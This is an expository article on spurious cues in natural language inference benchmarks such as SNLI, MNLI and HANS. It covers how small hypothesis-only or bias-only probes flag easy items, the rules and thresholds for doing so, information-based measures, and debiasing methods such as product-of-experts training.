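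The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted how often each one works in the MNLI training set. Lexical overlap is right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261, the subsequence heuristic is right in 1,274 and wrong in 72, and the constituent heuristic is right in 1,004 and wrong in 58. The 261 failures are weak evidence against lexical overlap. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when "I don't care" is paired with "I care". A model could get these right with another shortcut, answering contradiction whenever only the premise has a negation.

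To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates per heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for 30,000 in all. They chose a vocabulary in which every noun plausibly goes with every verb, so a model can't use implausible pairings, such as a book reading a student, as a clue to the label. They used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each grammatical pattern the test needs. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing is right half the time.

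BERT, the strongest of the four models trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS examples where the heuristics give the right answer, it scored between 95% and 99%. Where they give the wrong answer, it scored 16% on lexical overlap, 4% on subsequences and 16% on constituents. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, BERT always labelled it as entailed, so it treated "The lawyer called the judge" as following from "The judge called the lawyer".

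People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76%, with similar accuracy on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), and three linguists averaged 97%. BERT's errors, by contrast, were nearly all on non-entailments, as one would expect from a model that follows the heuristics.

McCoy and colleagues think the training data was largely responsible. When they added 30,000 examples from the HANS templates to MNLI, about 8% of its size, BERT scored almost perfectly on new examples from the same templates. When they withheld some templates, BERT did well on some of the unfamiliar constructions but got every entailed passive sentence wrong, probably because the added data still had many passives labelled non-entailment.

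A low HANS score is also hard to interpret, because HANS uses grammatical constructions that are rare in MNLI. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compared HANS with the MNLI development items in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. On non-entailed items, RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, scored 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on the MNLI items, while BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%. Both sets have high overlap, so overlap alone cannot explain the gap. Some of it presumably comes from constructions such as passives and "probably", which these models had seldom seen in MNLI.

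Scores can vary widely between training runs of the same model. *UNMASK* reports 9.5% for BERT on non-entailed lexical overlap items, with a spread of 9.8 points. Debiasing with PMI words raised this to 40.1%, and debiasing with cues that span both sentences raised it to 54.3%. The 54.3% score has a spread of 19 points, so the advantage of the two-sentence cues is uncertain.

Recent models do much better. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested small open models on 300 HANS items. Seven were decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. The five with at least 3 billion parameters scored between 89% and 94%, while the two with fewer than a billion scored 68% and 74%. These two did fairly well on lexical overlap and subsequence items but got only 16% to 21% of the non-entailed constituent items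 right, and constituent items make up more than half of the sample.

Letting a model reason before answering also helps. Gemma4-8B rose from 81% to 92%. Qwen3.5-4B was right on 99.5% of the items where it finished reasoning, but it often ran out of its 2,048 tokens, so it scored 81% overall. When Gemma4-8B had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first, it made the opposite mistake to BERT and chose entailment for only 22% of the items, when half are entailments. These models differ from BERT in size, training data and purpose, so it is unclear which difference explains their improvement over the 2019 models, which failed almost completely on HANS.

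### Whether every word that predicts a label is a flaw

Researchers disagree about whether every cue is a flaw in the data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position, arguing that in a language understanding task no single word should carry any information about the label, because meaning comes from how words combine. With three labels, p(label | word) should be one third for every word. "Amazing" predicts a good movie review, but a competent reader knows that it can occur in a bad one. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems.

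They model human bias as a habit of discarding examples. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and people drop a fraction *r* of the examples in which a word comes with one of them. For every example with the favored label, 1 − *r* remain with the other, so the favored label's share becomes

1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

With no bias, the share is one half, and if people discard half of the unwanted examples, it is two thirds. Collecting more data in the same way does not change the share, but it makes the skew easier to detect.

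To detect it, Gardner and colleagues compute a *z*-statistic for each word, where *p̂* is the observed share of the label, *p*₀ is the share expected without bias, and *n* is the number of occurrences:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

For SNLI, *p*₀ is one third. Testing about 28,000 words at once would produce many false positives, so a Bonferroni correction divides the significance level of 0.01 by the number of words. A word then needs a *z* of about 5 to count as significant.

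The invented counts from earlier show how *z* differs from PMI. "Asleep", with 900 of 1,000 occurrences in contradictions, has a *z* of 38. "Snoozing", with five out of five, gets 3.2 and fails, though the formula is only approximate at such small counts. If 37% of the 40,000 occurrences of a common word such as "to" were in neutral hypotheses, its PMI would be only 0.10, but its *z* would be 15.6. In the real data, "to" and "for" have the highest *z* for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. Weak, frequent cues like these probably help a classifier do well when the famous give-away words are rare.

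A large *z* does not imply a large effect, because with enough data even a trivial skew becomes significant. Gardner and colleagues therefore tested whether models pick up these words by giving single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The researchers concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the words in real sentences.

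Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that words can predict labels even when no annotator is biased. He uses restaurant reviews as an example. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose 90% of positive reviews read "was great" and 10% "wasn't disappointing", while 70% of negative reviews read "was disappointing" and 30% "wasn't great". If both kinds of review are equally common, "wasn't" appears in three negative reviews for every positive one, and "great" in three positive reviews for every negative one. Both words predict the label, even though every reviewer wrote an ordinary, sincere sentence. For every word to be uninformative, positive and negative reviews would both have to use negation exactly half the time. Real language has far more constructions to balance, so Eisenstein concludes that almost no dataset could meet the standard that no word predicts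 the label.

Eisenstein also points out that a word can matter without predicting the label. If reviewers used negation exactly half the time, "wasn't" would not predict the label on its own, but changing it to "was" would still flip the meaning of every review. He would reserve "spurious" for words that predict the label but can be replaced without changing it. If people happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but changing "the pizza was great" to "the sushi was great" leaves the review positive. Sorting words this way takes knowledge of the task, because counts alone can't show how editing a sentence would affect its label.

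### The case of "not"

Negation did much to start this line of research. Gardner and colleagues call it "surprising and problematic" that "not" strongly signals the label, and by their test this signal is a clear flaw. The phrase "does not … any" occurs in at least 200 MNLI training hypotheses, 91.9% of them contradictions, which gives a *z* of at least 17.

The verdict is different by Eisenstein's standard, because the label often depends on "not". Joshi and colleagues give the premise that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which contradicts the premise only because of "not". They distinguish the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an item's label would change if the word were different, from the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding the word to an item with another label would produce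 the label in question. "Not" is often necessary for contradiction but rarely sufficient, since "The shop is not open" follows from "The shop is closed". A director's name in a movie review is neither necessary nor sufficient for the review's label. Joshi and colleagues put word overlap in the same category as "not", because replacing a shared word usually breaks an entailment, but sharing every word does not guarantee one.

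They also note that "not" is linked to contradiction both by its meaning and by the workers' habit of negating the premise whenever they needed a contradiction. Counting how often words appear with each label doesn't separate the two. Eisenstein admits that his framework doesn't explain why people worry about negation in particular. In the restaurant reviews, it treats "wasn't" and "great" the same way, so anyone who wants to balance only one of them across the labels needs a further reason.

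The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate flaws in benchmarks from flaws in models. If nine in ten hypotheses with a certain negation word are contradictions, a classifier can score well on them without reading a premise. That is a defect of the benchmark, whatever the word means, and Gardner and colleagues have the right test for it. But a model that changes its answer when someone deletes "not" may be reading correctly, so sensitivity to the word isn't evidence of a shortcut. Better evidence comes from items where "not" is present and the answer isn't contradiction, or from removing function words altogether, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did with current models.

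## How a small classifier's confidence flags easy items

A text classifier can add up all the cues in a hypothesis and return a probability for each label, which gives every item a score for how strongly its wording suggests an answer. A list of cue words is not enough to sort a benchmark into easy and hard items, because the strongest cues are rare and many hypotheses contain several weak ones that point to different labels. A small supervised classifier used this way is called a shallow probe, a bias-only model or a weak learner. It reads only an item's text, unlike probes trained on a language model's internal activations.

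The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose what the probe reads: the hypothesis alone, or both sentences if the probe is very small.
2. Choose the model, such as logistic regression on words and word pairs, fastText or a tiny BERT.
3. Train it on labelled items.
4. Run it on items outside its training data.
5. Record the probability of each label for each item.
6. Apply a rule that turns the probabilities into flags.
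7. Check the flags, with statistics and by reading some of the items.

Items that the rule picks out are flagged, or easy, and the rest are unflagged, or hard.

### What the probe reads

A classifier that reads only the hypothesis cannot do inference, however large it is, but it also cannot detect cues such as word overlap with the premise. A classifier that reads both sentences can detect those cues, but it may also do some inference, so an item it flags may not have a shortcut. Researchers try to prevent this by keeping such a classifier very small.

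In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned TinyBERT on complete MNLI pairs. TinyBERT has two layers and about 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the standard BERT. It scored 67% on the matched development set, where the standard BERT scored 84%. Without premises, fastText reached 54% on the matched test set. On HANS, TinyBERT got 99.8% of the entailed items right and 0.4% of the others, so it labeled almost every pair with high word overlap as entailment.

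A more controlled option is to give the probe a few measurements instead of the two sentences. To train a model against the overlap heuristics in HANS, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses a probe that receives only features describing which words the sentences share, such as whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This guarantees that the probe does no inference, but it works only for cues that someone already suspects.

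Logistic regression is the easiest model to follow by hand. Training gives each word and each bigram (a pair of neighboring words) a weight for each label. For a new hypothesis, the probe adds up the weights into a score *s* for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(label) = exp(*s* for that label) / sum of exp(*s*) over all three labels

Suppose "Nobody is playing music" gets scores of −0.1 for entailment, 0.1 for neutral and 3.0 for contradiction, mostly because "Nobody" has a large weight for contradiction. The exponentials are 0.90, 1.11 and 20.09. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.91.

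Gururangan and colleagues used fastText. For MNLI they also included sequences of four characters as features and dropped words that occurred fewer than ten times. Their other two classifiers, a logistic regression and a neural model, did about as well, so the choice among simple hypothesis-only probes doesn't seem to matter much for overall accuracy, though it can matter more for which items are flagged.

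### Scoring items outside the training data

A probe may memorize a rare word in a training item, such as an unusual name in a neutral hypothesis, and then label that item correctly with high confidence. Researchers therefore score only items that the probe has not trained on. This is easy for the development and test items of SNLI and MNLI, because both datasets have large training splits.

Some benchmarks consist only of a test set, and researchers sometimes want to flag the training items. Both cases need cross-fitting. With 1,000 items, we would divide them at random into five folds of 200, train a probe on four folds, score the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been scored. Each item then has a score from a probe that was not trained on it.

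Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend cross-fitting for benchmarks that combine images or video with text, most of which come without a training set. They withhold the images, much as a hypothesis-only classifier withholds the premise. They fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the questions and answer options of four folds, then score each multiple-choice question in the fifth by the probability the model gives its correct option. This took 36 minutes on one GPU for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos. Brown and colleagues also argue that cross-fitting can expose quirks specific to the test items, which a probe trained on separate data might miss.

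They also score the same model before any fine-tuning, to separate what it already knew from what it learned from the other folds. On VSI-Bench, fine-tuning raised its average score from 24.7 to 42.7, so the text of the questions contains patterns that a model can learn. On MMMU, which demands a lot of subject knowledge, the score fell slightly, from 34.2 to 33.6. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of the MMMU multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by using general knowledge. Subtracting the score before fine-tuning would probably work less well in NLI, because a model that hasn't been trained on the task would probably answer neutral when it gets no premise.

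Random folds can give misleading scores when items are related. Several VSI-Bench questions may concern the same scene, so a probe can learn facts about that scene from its training folds. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in one fold, the score of a second probe, a random forest, fell from 43.0 to 38.8. The language model's gain barely changed, from 17.9 points to 17.0.

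In NLI, the error can also make an item look harder than it is. Each SNLI caption has three hypotheses, one for each label. If two of them are in the training folds, a probe that reads both sentences may learn to associate the caption with those two labels, but the held-out item always has the third. Keeping all items with the same premise in one fold avoids this. In datasets that reuse a hypothesis with different labels, items that share a hypothesis also need to stay in one fold.

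Hand-made features can leak answers too. Some of the random forest's features are averages of correct answers in the training folds, such as the typical size of a dishwasher. This is legitimate as long as no feature depends on the correct answer to the question being scored. To check this, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and confirming that none of its features change.

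### Three rules for using the probabilities

The oldest rule flags an item as easy if the probe's most probable label is correct. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI and MNLI test sets this way in 2018, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis still used the rule in November 2026 to split MNLI for current models.

A stricter rule flags an item only if the probe's probability for the correct label reaches a threshold, such as 0.8. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, treat this probability as a measure of bias. An item with a probability close to 1 probably contains a shortcut. If the probability is close to 0, the probe has made a confident error and the item is probably hard.

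Another rule applies the threshold to the highest probability, whichever label it belongs to. This rule doesn't need the correct label, so it works on unlabelled items. The table applies all three rules to invented items, with a threshold of 0.8. The probabilities are for entailment, neutral and contradiction, in that order.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Probabilities | Prediction correct | Correct label reaches 0.8 | Any label reaches 0.8 |
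|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man is playing the guitar on a street corner. | Nobody is playing music. | Contradiction | 0.04, 0.05, 0.91 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A microphone stands on an empty stage. | Nobody is on the stage. | Entailment | 0.05, 0.04, 0.91 | No | No | Yes |
| A woman is reading on a train. | She is reading to pass the time. | Neutral | 0.10, 0.72, 0.18 | Yes | No | No |
| A woman is reading on a train. | The train is moving. | Neutral | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | Yes | No | No |
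| A woman is reading on a train. | The woman is on a bus. | Contradiction | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | No | No | No |

If a correct prediction is enough to flag an item as easy, "The train is moving" is flagged along with "Nobody is playing music", even though the classifier gives its correct label, neutral, a probability of only 0.35, barely above chance. Requiring a probability of at least 0.8 for the correct label excludes it, but also excludes "She is reading to pass the time", whose purpose clause is a real cue of moderate strength.

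Only the rule that ignores the correct label flags "Nobody is on the stage", where a strong cue points to the wrong answer. The other rules leave it among the hard items with "The woman is on a bus", which has no clear cue, but the two items differ as tests. Suppose one model compares the sentences correctly, and another follows cues and guesses at random when there are none. Both score 100% on items where the cue is right. The cue-following model gets a third of the items right where there is no cue and none where the cue is misleading, so items with misleading cues separate the two models most sharply. These items are also scarce. If 0.91 is an accurate probability, a cue that strong is misleading in only nine items out of a hundred.

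Sanh and colleagues sorted by hand 1,000 MNLI training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high certainty. TinyBERT had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of these (43% of the total) had a negation in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment for 51%, and in most of these (also 43% of the total) the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. Negation and word overlap are the two best-known cues in MNLI, and TinyBERT learned to use them without anyone specifying them in advance.

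In one of their examples, the premise asks what explains "the stunning logical inconsistencies" in a book, and the hypothesis is that nothing can explain them. TinyBERT answered contradiction, while the official label is entailment. That label is debatable, since the premise is only a question. Some confident errors come from misleading cues and others from bad labels, and someone has to read the items to tell which. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, also found mislabelled items among the hardest ones in SNLI and in CoLA, a benchmark for judging whether sentences are grammatical.

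Liu and colleagues used lists of phrases, rather than a classifier, to separate misleading cues from helpful ones. They kept phrases that occur with one label in more than 80% of cases in SNLI, or 70% in MNLI, where cues are weaker. They counted an item as easy if all its listed phrases pointed to the correct label, and hard if all of them pointed to other labels. They left out items with both kinds of phrase. One hard item describes a bare-chested man with his head in a toilet seat. Its hypothesis calls him "a gentleman with no chest hair" who wrangles his way through the seat. The correct label is entailment, but "no" suggests contradiction (82.7%) and "his way" suggests neutral (82.4%).

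This method leaves most items unclassified. Of the nearly 10,000 items in the SNLI test data, the two sets contain only 327 and 1,760. The paper lists 327 as the size of the easy set, but the two figures are almost certainly swapped. Phrases that predict the correct label more than 80% of the time should help on many more items than they mislead on, and 1,760 is 84% of the two sets combined.

### Confidence as information

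A probability of 0.80 does not always represent the same amount of evidence. It is far above chance in a benchmark with three equally common labels, but it is lower than the 85% majority baseline of Add-one RTE. Ethayarajh and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call pointwise V-information (PVI), where V stands for the kind of model that makes the predictions:

PVI = log₂ P(correct label | text) − log₂ P(correct label)

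The first probability comes from a model trained on the texts and labels. The second comes from a copy trained on empty inputs, which can learn only how common each label is. Both are computed on held-out items. The result, in bits, is the information the model gains about the correct label from reading the text.

With three equally common labels, a probability of 0.91 gives log₂(0.91 × 3), about 1.45 bits. The maximum is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A probability of one third gives zero, and anything lower gives a negative number, meaning the text misled the model. The five invented items score, in table order, 1.45, −2.74, 1.11, 0.07 and −0.01 bits. By the same formula, a probability of 0.80 gives about 1.26 bits with three balanced labels, but −0.09 bits for the common label in Add-one RTE.

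The model gets every item above 0.58 bits right, because the correct label then has a probability above one half and must be the most probable of the three. It gets every item below zero wrong, because some other label must then have a probability above one third. Between these two values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is split between the other labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that predictions started to go wrong at about 0.5 bits in SNLI, MNLI and CoLA, which corresponds to a probability of 0.47 in a benchmark with three balanced labels.

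They also used the measure to compare parts of the input. The table gives the average in bits for BERT on SNLI items of each label.

| What BERT reads | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both sentences, words in random order | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Only words that occur in both sentences | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
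| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The hypothesis alone supplies about half the information that BERT gets from the complete pair. The premise alone supplies almost none, as expected from the way workers wrote SNLI. The hypothesis-only classifier gets about two thirds of the items right but averages only 0.57 bits, because confident errors lower the average sharply. The −2.74 bits for "Nobody is on the stage" cancel out the gains from nearly two items like "Nobody is playing music", whereas every error lowers accuracy by the same amount.

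For the same reason, a probe can lose information while its accuracy hardly changes. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten epochs. By the end, test-set information was at its lowest for all four, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. A probe trained for too long may therefore still be acceptable for the rule based only on correct predictions, but its probabilities will be a poor basis for a threshold.

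### How many flagged items are lucky guesses

The problem with "The train is moving" must affect many items in a real benchmark, and a simple model gives an idea of how many. Suppose that each hypothesis either has a cue that settles the label or has no useful cue at all, in which case the probe's prediction is a random pick from three labels. If *k* is the share of hypotheses with a decisive cue, the probe's accuracy is

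*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 3, and therefore *k* = (3*a* − 1) / 2

For fastText's 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, *k* is 0.505, so 505 of every 1,000 items would have a decisive cue. The classifier would guess on the other 495 and get 165 right by luck. The rule would thus flag 670 items, about a quarter of them because of lucky guesses. For the 53.9% on the matched half of MNLI, *k* is only 0.31, and about 43% of the flags would come from lucky guesses. These lucky items are no easier than the ones in the hard set.

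The calculation depends on four assumptions: the labels are equally common, guesses are evenly spread, a cue never misleads, and a cue either settles the label or gives no information about it. The labels are nearly equally common in SNLI and MNLI, but the errors that Sanh and colleagues collected show that cues sometimes mislead.

The fourth is the most doubtful, because a cue can rule out one label without showing which of the other two is correct. Test designers have long known that students with partial knowledge eliminate some options on multiple-choice exams before guessing. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, describes the same behavior in language models, which can pick the odd one out from the answer options without seeing the question.

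The estimates change a lot if we relax these assumptions one at a time. The table gives the share of correctly predicted items that are lucky guesses.

| Assumption about items without a decisive cue | SNLI (67.0% accuracy) | MNLI matched (53.9% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction is a random pick from three labels | 25% | 43% |
| As above, but a tenth of all items have a cue that misleads | 17% | 33% |
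| Weak cues always rule out one label, leaving a random pick from two | 49% | 86% |

The last row is an extreme case, but even there the flag reflects something about the item, because the wording rules out one wrong answer. Still, under any of these assumptions, a sizable minority of the flags on SNLI, and at least a third on MNLI, would be weak evidence of a strong shortcut. Setting a threshold on the probability of the correct label removes most of the lucky guesses, provided that the probabilities are accurate.

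### Choosing a threshold

A probe is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, labels to which it gives a probability of about 0.9 should be correct about nine times in ten. Researchers check this by grouping items by probability and comparing each group's average probability with the share of items the probe labeled correctly. In *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this for two kinds of probe from earlier work, one that used overlap features on MNLI and one that read only the claims in FEVER. Both were poorly calibrated. If a probe is overconfident, many items above a threshold of 0.8 will have cues too weak to justify that probability.

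A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the scores for all labels by a number *T* before converting them into probabilities. Researchers choose the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled items. With *T* = 2, the 0.91 for "Nobody is playing music" drops to 0.69, so the item is no longer flagged at a threshold of 0.8. Temperature scaling never changes which label is most probable, so it doesn't affect the rule that requires only a correct prediction.

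There is no standard confidence threshold. A high threshold flags a small set of items with strong cues, and lowering it catches more shortcuts but also more items the classifier gets right by chance. Liu and colleagues used 0.8 but lowered it to 0.7 for MNLI to get sets of a reasonable size, which is a practical compromise. When comparing benchmarks, it seems wise to report results at several thresholds, since a single cut-off can flag far fewer items in one benchmark just because its cues are weaker.

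### Using the same probabilities in training

The probe's probabilities can also reduce the influence of biased examples while a main model is training. The simplest way, used as a baseline by Clark and colleagues in 2019, is to multiply each example's contribution by one minus the probe's probability for the correct label. "Nobody is playing music" then has a weight of 0.09, and "Nobody is on the stage" a weight of 0.95. Their main method is a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales them to add up to one. If the probe already gives the correct label 0.91, the combined prediction is good and the main model has little to correct. If the probe gives it 0.05, the main model has to favor that label strongly to compensate. Researchers discard the probe after training. In experiments by Sanh and colleagues with TinyBERT as the probe, this method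 raised the standard BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed items of HANS from 27% to 56% but lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 81.4%.

Weighting examples goes wrong if it ignores the correct label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) divides each example's weight by the probe's highest probability raised to the power 1.5. Both "Nobody" items then get a weight of 1.15 before rescaling, while "The train is moving" gets 4.83. This gives little weight to examples with misleading cues, even though they could teach the model the most about not trusting "Nobody".

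The weights also fail when a cue only rules out a label. Clark and colleagues added a token to MNLI hypotheses, and the token matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually eliminated one answer. Their probe gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 for almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal and did not counter the cue. A threshold of 0.8 would also miss such a cue, because 0.5 falls below it.

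### How small the probe must be

A hypothesis-only probe can't compare the hypothesis with the premise, however large it is, because its input doesn't include the premise. Small size still helps, because a large pretrained model has more knowledge of the world and may have been trained on the benchmark's items. If a probe reads both sentences, only its small size prevents it from doing inference.

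Sanh and colleagues varied the size of their probe from 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters and used each version to train a main model. As the probe grew, the main model at first improved on the non-entailed HANS items and lost a little accuracy on MNLI. With the largest probe, the main model got 97% of those HANS items right, but only 3% of the entailed ones and 28% of MNLI, which is worse than guessing. The large probe labelled so many examples correctly that the main model had little left to learn except to predict something different. If used to flag easy items, such a probe would mark much of the benchmark as easy just because it can do the task.

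In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) had the same problem with probes that had at most half as many parameters as the main model. When they trained such a probe on its own and then froze it, the main model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. They concluded that the probe had learned far more than the bias. A probe can therefore be smaller than the main model without being shallow. They got better results by training the two models together, with a method that discourages both from learning the same patterns. Even then, using two models of equal size often gave worse results than no debiasing.

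They also point out that shallow patterns can be legitimate. If a question about an image starts with "How many", the answer is clearly a number. To account for this, they use the small model to eliminate very improbable answers and the large one to choose among the rest. In NLI, a cue that rules out one label may similarly reflect ordinary knowledge of language.

Another way to make a probe shallow is to give it little data. Utama and colleagues attached a code, which usually gave away the label, to 30% of the MNLI training hypotheses. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test items where the code was right and almost zero where it was wrong, so even a large model picks up this kind of surface pattern first. They therefore used a copy of the main model as the probe, trained it on a small random sample and scored the remaining examples. One pass through 5,000 examples gave probabilities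 of only about 0.4 for most predictions, too close to the one third expected from guessing among three labels to be useful. Three passes through 2,000 examples made the probe confident enough.

The best probe size also depends on the cue. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, trained separate probes for separate cues and compared the resulting main models. For MNLI items whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise, a tiny BERT worked best. With it, the main model got 45% of the misleading items right, compared with 39% with logistic regression and 29% without a probe. For claims in FEVER, the standard BERT was the best probe, but that result is partly circular because Zhao and colleagues had used a standard BERT to decide which claims were predictable. All these experiments measure how much a probe helps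 to train another model, which is not quite the same as measuring whether it flags the right items.

Different probes can flag different items even when they lead to the same conclusion about the benchmark as a whole. Brown and colleagues found learnable shortcuts in VSI-Bench with both the language model and the random forest, but the two methods selected largely different questions for removal. Agreement was much better on SNLI, where Ethayarajh and colleagues report correlations above 0.80 between models' scores for individual items. Those models were given both sentences, however, and on CoLA, which gave BERT less information to work with, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65. A hypothesis-only probe on MNLI also has little information to work with, so a second probe, or at least a second training run, is an easy way to check whether a flag reflects the item itself or the particular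 probe.

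## What the flags miss and what they mark wrongly

Two hypothesis-only probes may agree on every item and still miss the same shortcuts, because neither is given the premise. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built versions of SNLI that a hypothesis-only probe cannot solve, but that a model given both sentences can solve without understanding either.

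The first version contains three copies of every item, each with a different label, and replaces the premise with the name of that label. "Animals are outdoors" then appears with the premises "Entailment", "Neutral" and "Contradiction". Because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, a hypothesis-only probe cannot beat chance, while a model that also reads the premise can simply copy the label from it. A premise-only probe would expose this, so the second version splits the label between the two sentences. It puts one code word (A, C or E) in the premise and another (B, D or F) in the hypothesis, and only the pair determines the label.

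| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so a single code word carries no information.

A logistic regression on word counts could not get all nine cells right, even with both sentences, because it only adds up one weight per word. To do so, its entailment score minus its neutral score would have to add up to a positive number over the three entailment cells and a negative number over the three neutral cells. But each set of three cells uses all six code words exactly once, so the two sums contain the same weights and must be equal. A fine-tuned encoder such as BERT can learn the pairs because it processes words in relation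 to one another.

Real hypotheses also contain cues that single words don't carry. In FN+, for example, a hypothesis can be ungrammatical even though each of its words is ordinary. Poliak and colleagues found few frequent words in FN+ that strongly favor one label. Their BiLSTM, which reads words in order, still predicted "not entailed" for 76% of the hypotheses with that label and 56% of the others.

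### Cues that need the premise

Feng and colleagues also looked for cross-sentence cues in the original SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%. This gain of 4.5 points amounts to 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only version got wrong, which the usual rule classifies as hard.

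One of these items has the premise "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." From the hypothesis alone, the model predicted entailment, and the training items with the most similar representations were captions of crying boys. When "camera" was added from the premise, the most similar items were mostly captions of children smiling at a camera, and the model correctly predicted contradiction. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because no person would infer from the word "camera" that a boy isn't crying. Their other example, which adds "train" to the hypothesis that a boy is playing with toys, is less clear-cut. A train in the caption does make toys a little more likely, so part of the 4.5 points may come from reasonable inference on a fragment of the premise.

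Hard items can also keep the word-overlap cue. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, sampled 276 easy and 285 hard SNLI hypotheses from Gururangan and colleagues' split. They ranked the three hypotheses for each premise by BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases, and labelled the highest entailment, the lowest contradiction and the middle one neutral. This rule did better on the hard items than on the easy items. The samples are small, but the result is plausible because a worker who reuses the premise's words leaves fewer giveaway words in the hypothesis.

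Verb frequency is another cue. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) measures it in several NLI datasets. In the RTE data, entailed and non-entailed hypotheses have verbs of similar frequency (62.2 and 60.1 on the paper's scale), so verb frequency in the hypothesis alone is a weak cue. The premises differ more, at 60.9 for entailed pairs and 73.0 for non-entailed ones. On average, the hypothesis has more common verbs than the premise when the premise entails it, and rarer verbs when it doesn't.

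They then tested four language models on Levy/Holt, a dataset of short sentence pairs that each contain one predicate and two names. The models' scores for separating entailed from non-entailed pairs were 8 to 14 points lower where the frequency cue pointed to the wrong answer. After fine-tuning on entailment data, the gap grew to 16–25 points. But the cue partly reflects meaning, because specific words such as "whisper" entail general ones such as "talk", and general words tend to be more common. In WordNet, a database of word meanings, the general verb of such a pair is about three times as frequent as the specific one. Deleting every item that fits the cue would therefore remove many ordinary entailments along with the shortcut.

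### When a flag marks knowledge of the world

Suppose a worker contradicts a photo caption with "A fish is riding a bicycle." A probe that labels this a contradiction without the caption will nearly always be right, and so would a person. Poliak and colleagues distinguish such knowledge of the world from the statistical quirks of a dataset, but a word-count probe does not separate them. It weights "asleep" because workers overused the word and "campaign" because campaigns have no feelings, and it adds both weights in the same way.

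Their results on SPR, the dataset about participants in events, suggest how to recognize the knowledge in practice. For three of its properties, always choosing the more common answer is right about 65% of the time. The hypothesis-only model reached 87% on whether a participant acted on purpose and 88% on whether it physically existed, but only 72% on whether it changed. The first two depend heavily on what kind of thing the participant is, which the noun usually reveals, while change depends more on what happened.

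Whether a flag on the fish sentence is a mistake depends on what the flag is for. It is correct if researchers want to know which items require the premise, but wrong if they want to find careless writing. It is harmful if they use it to train a model to distrust such items, because the model would learn to ignore a good reason for doubting the sentence.

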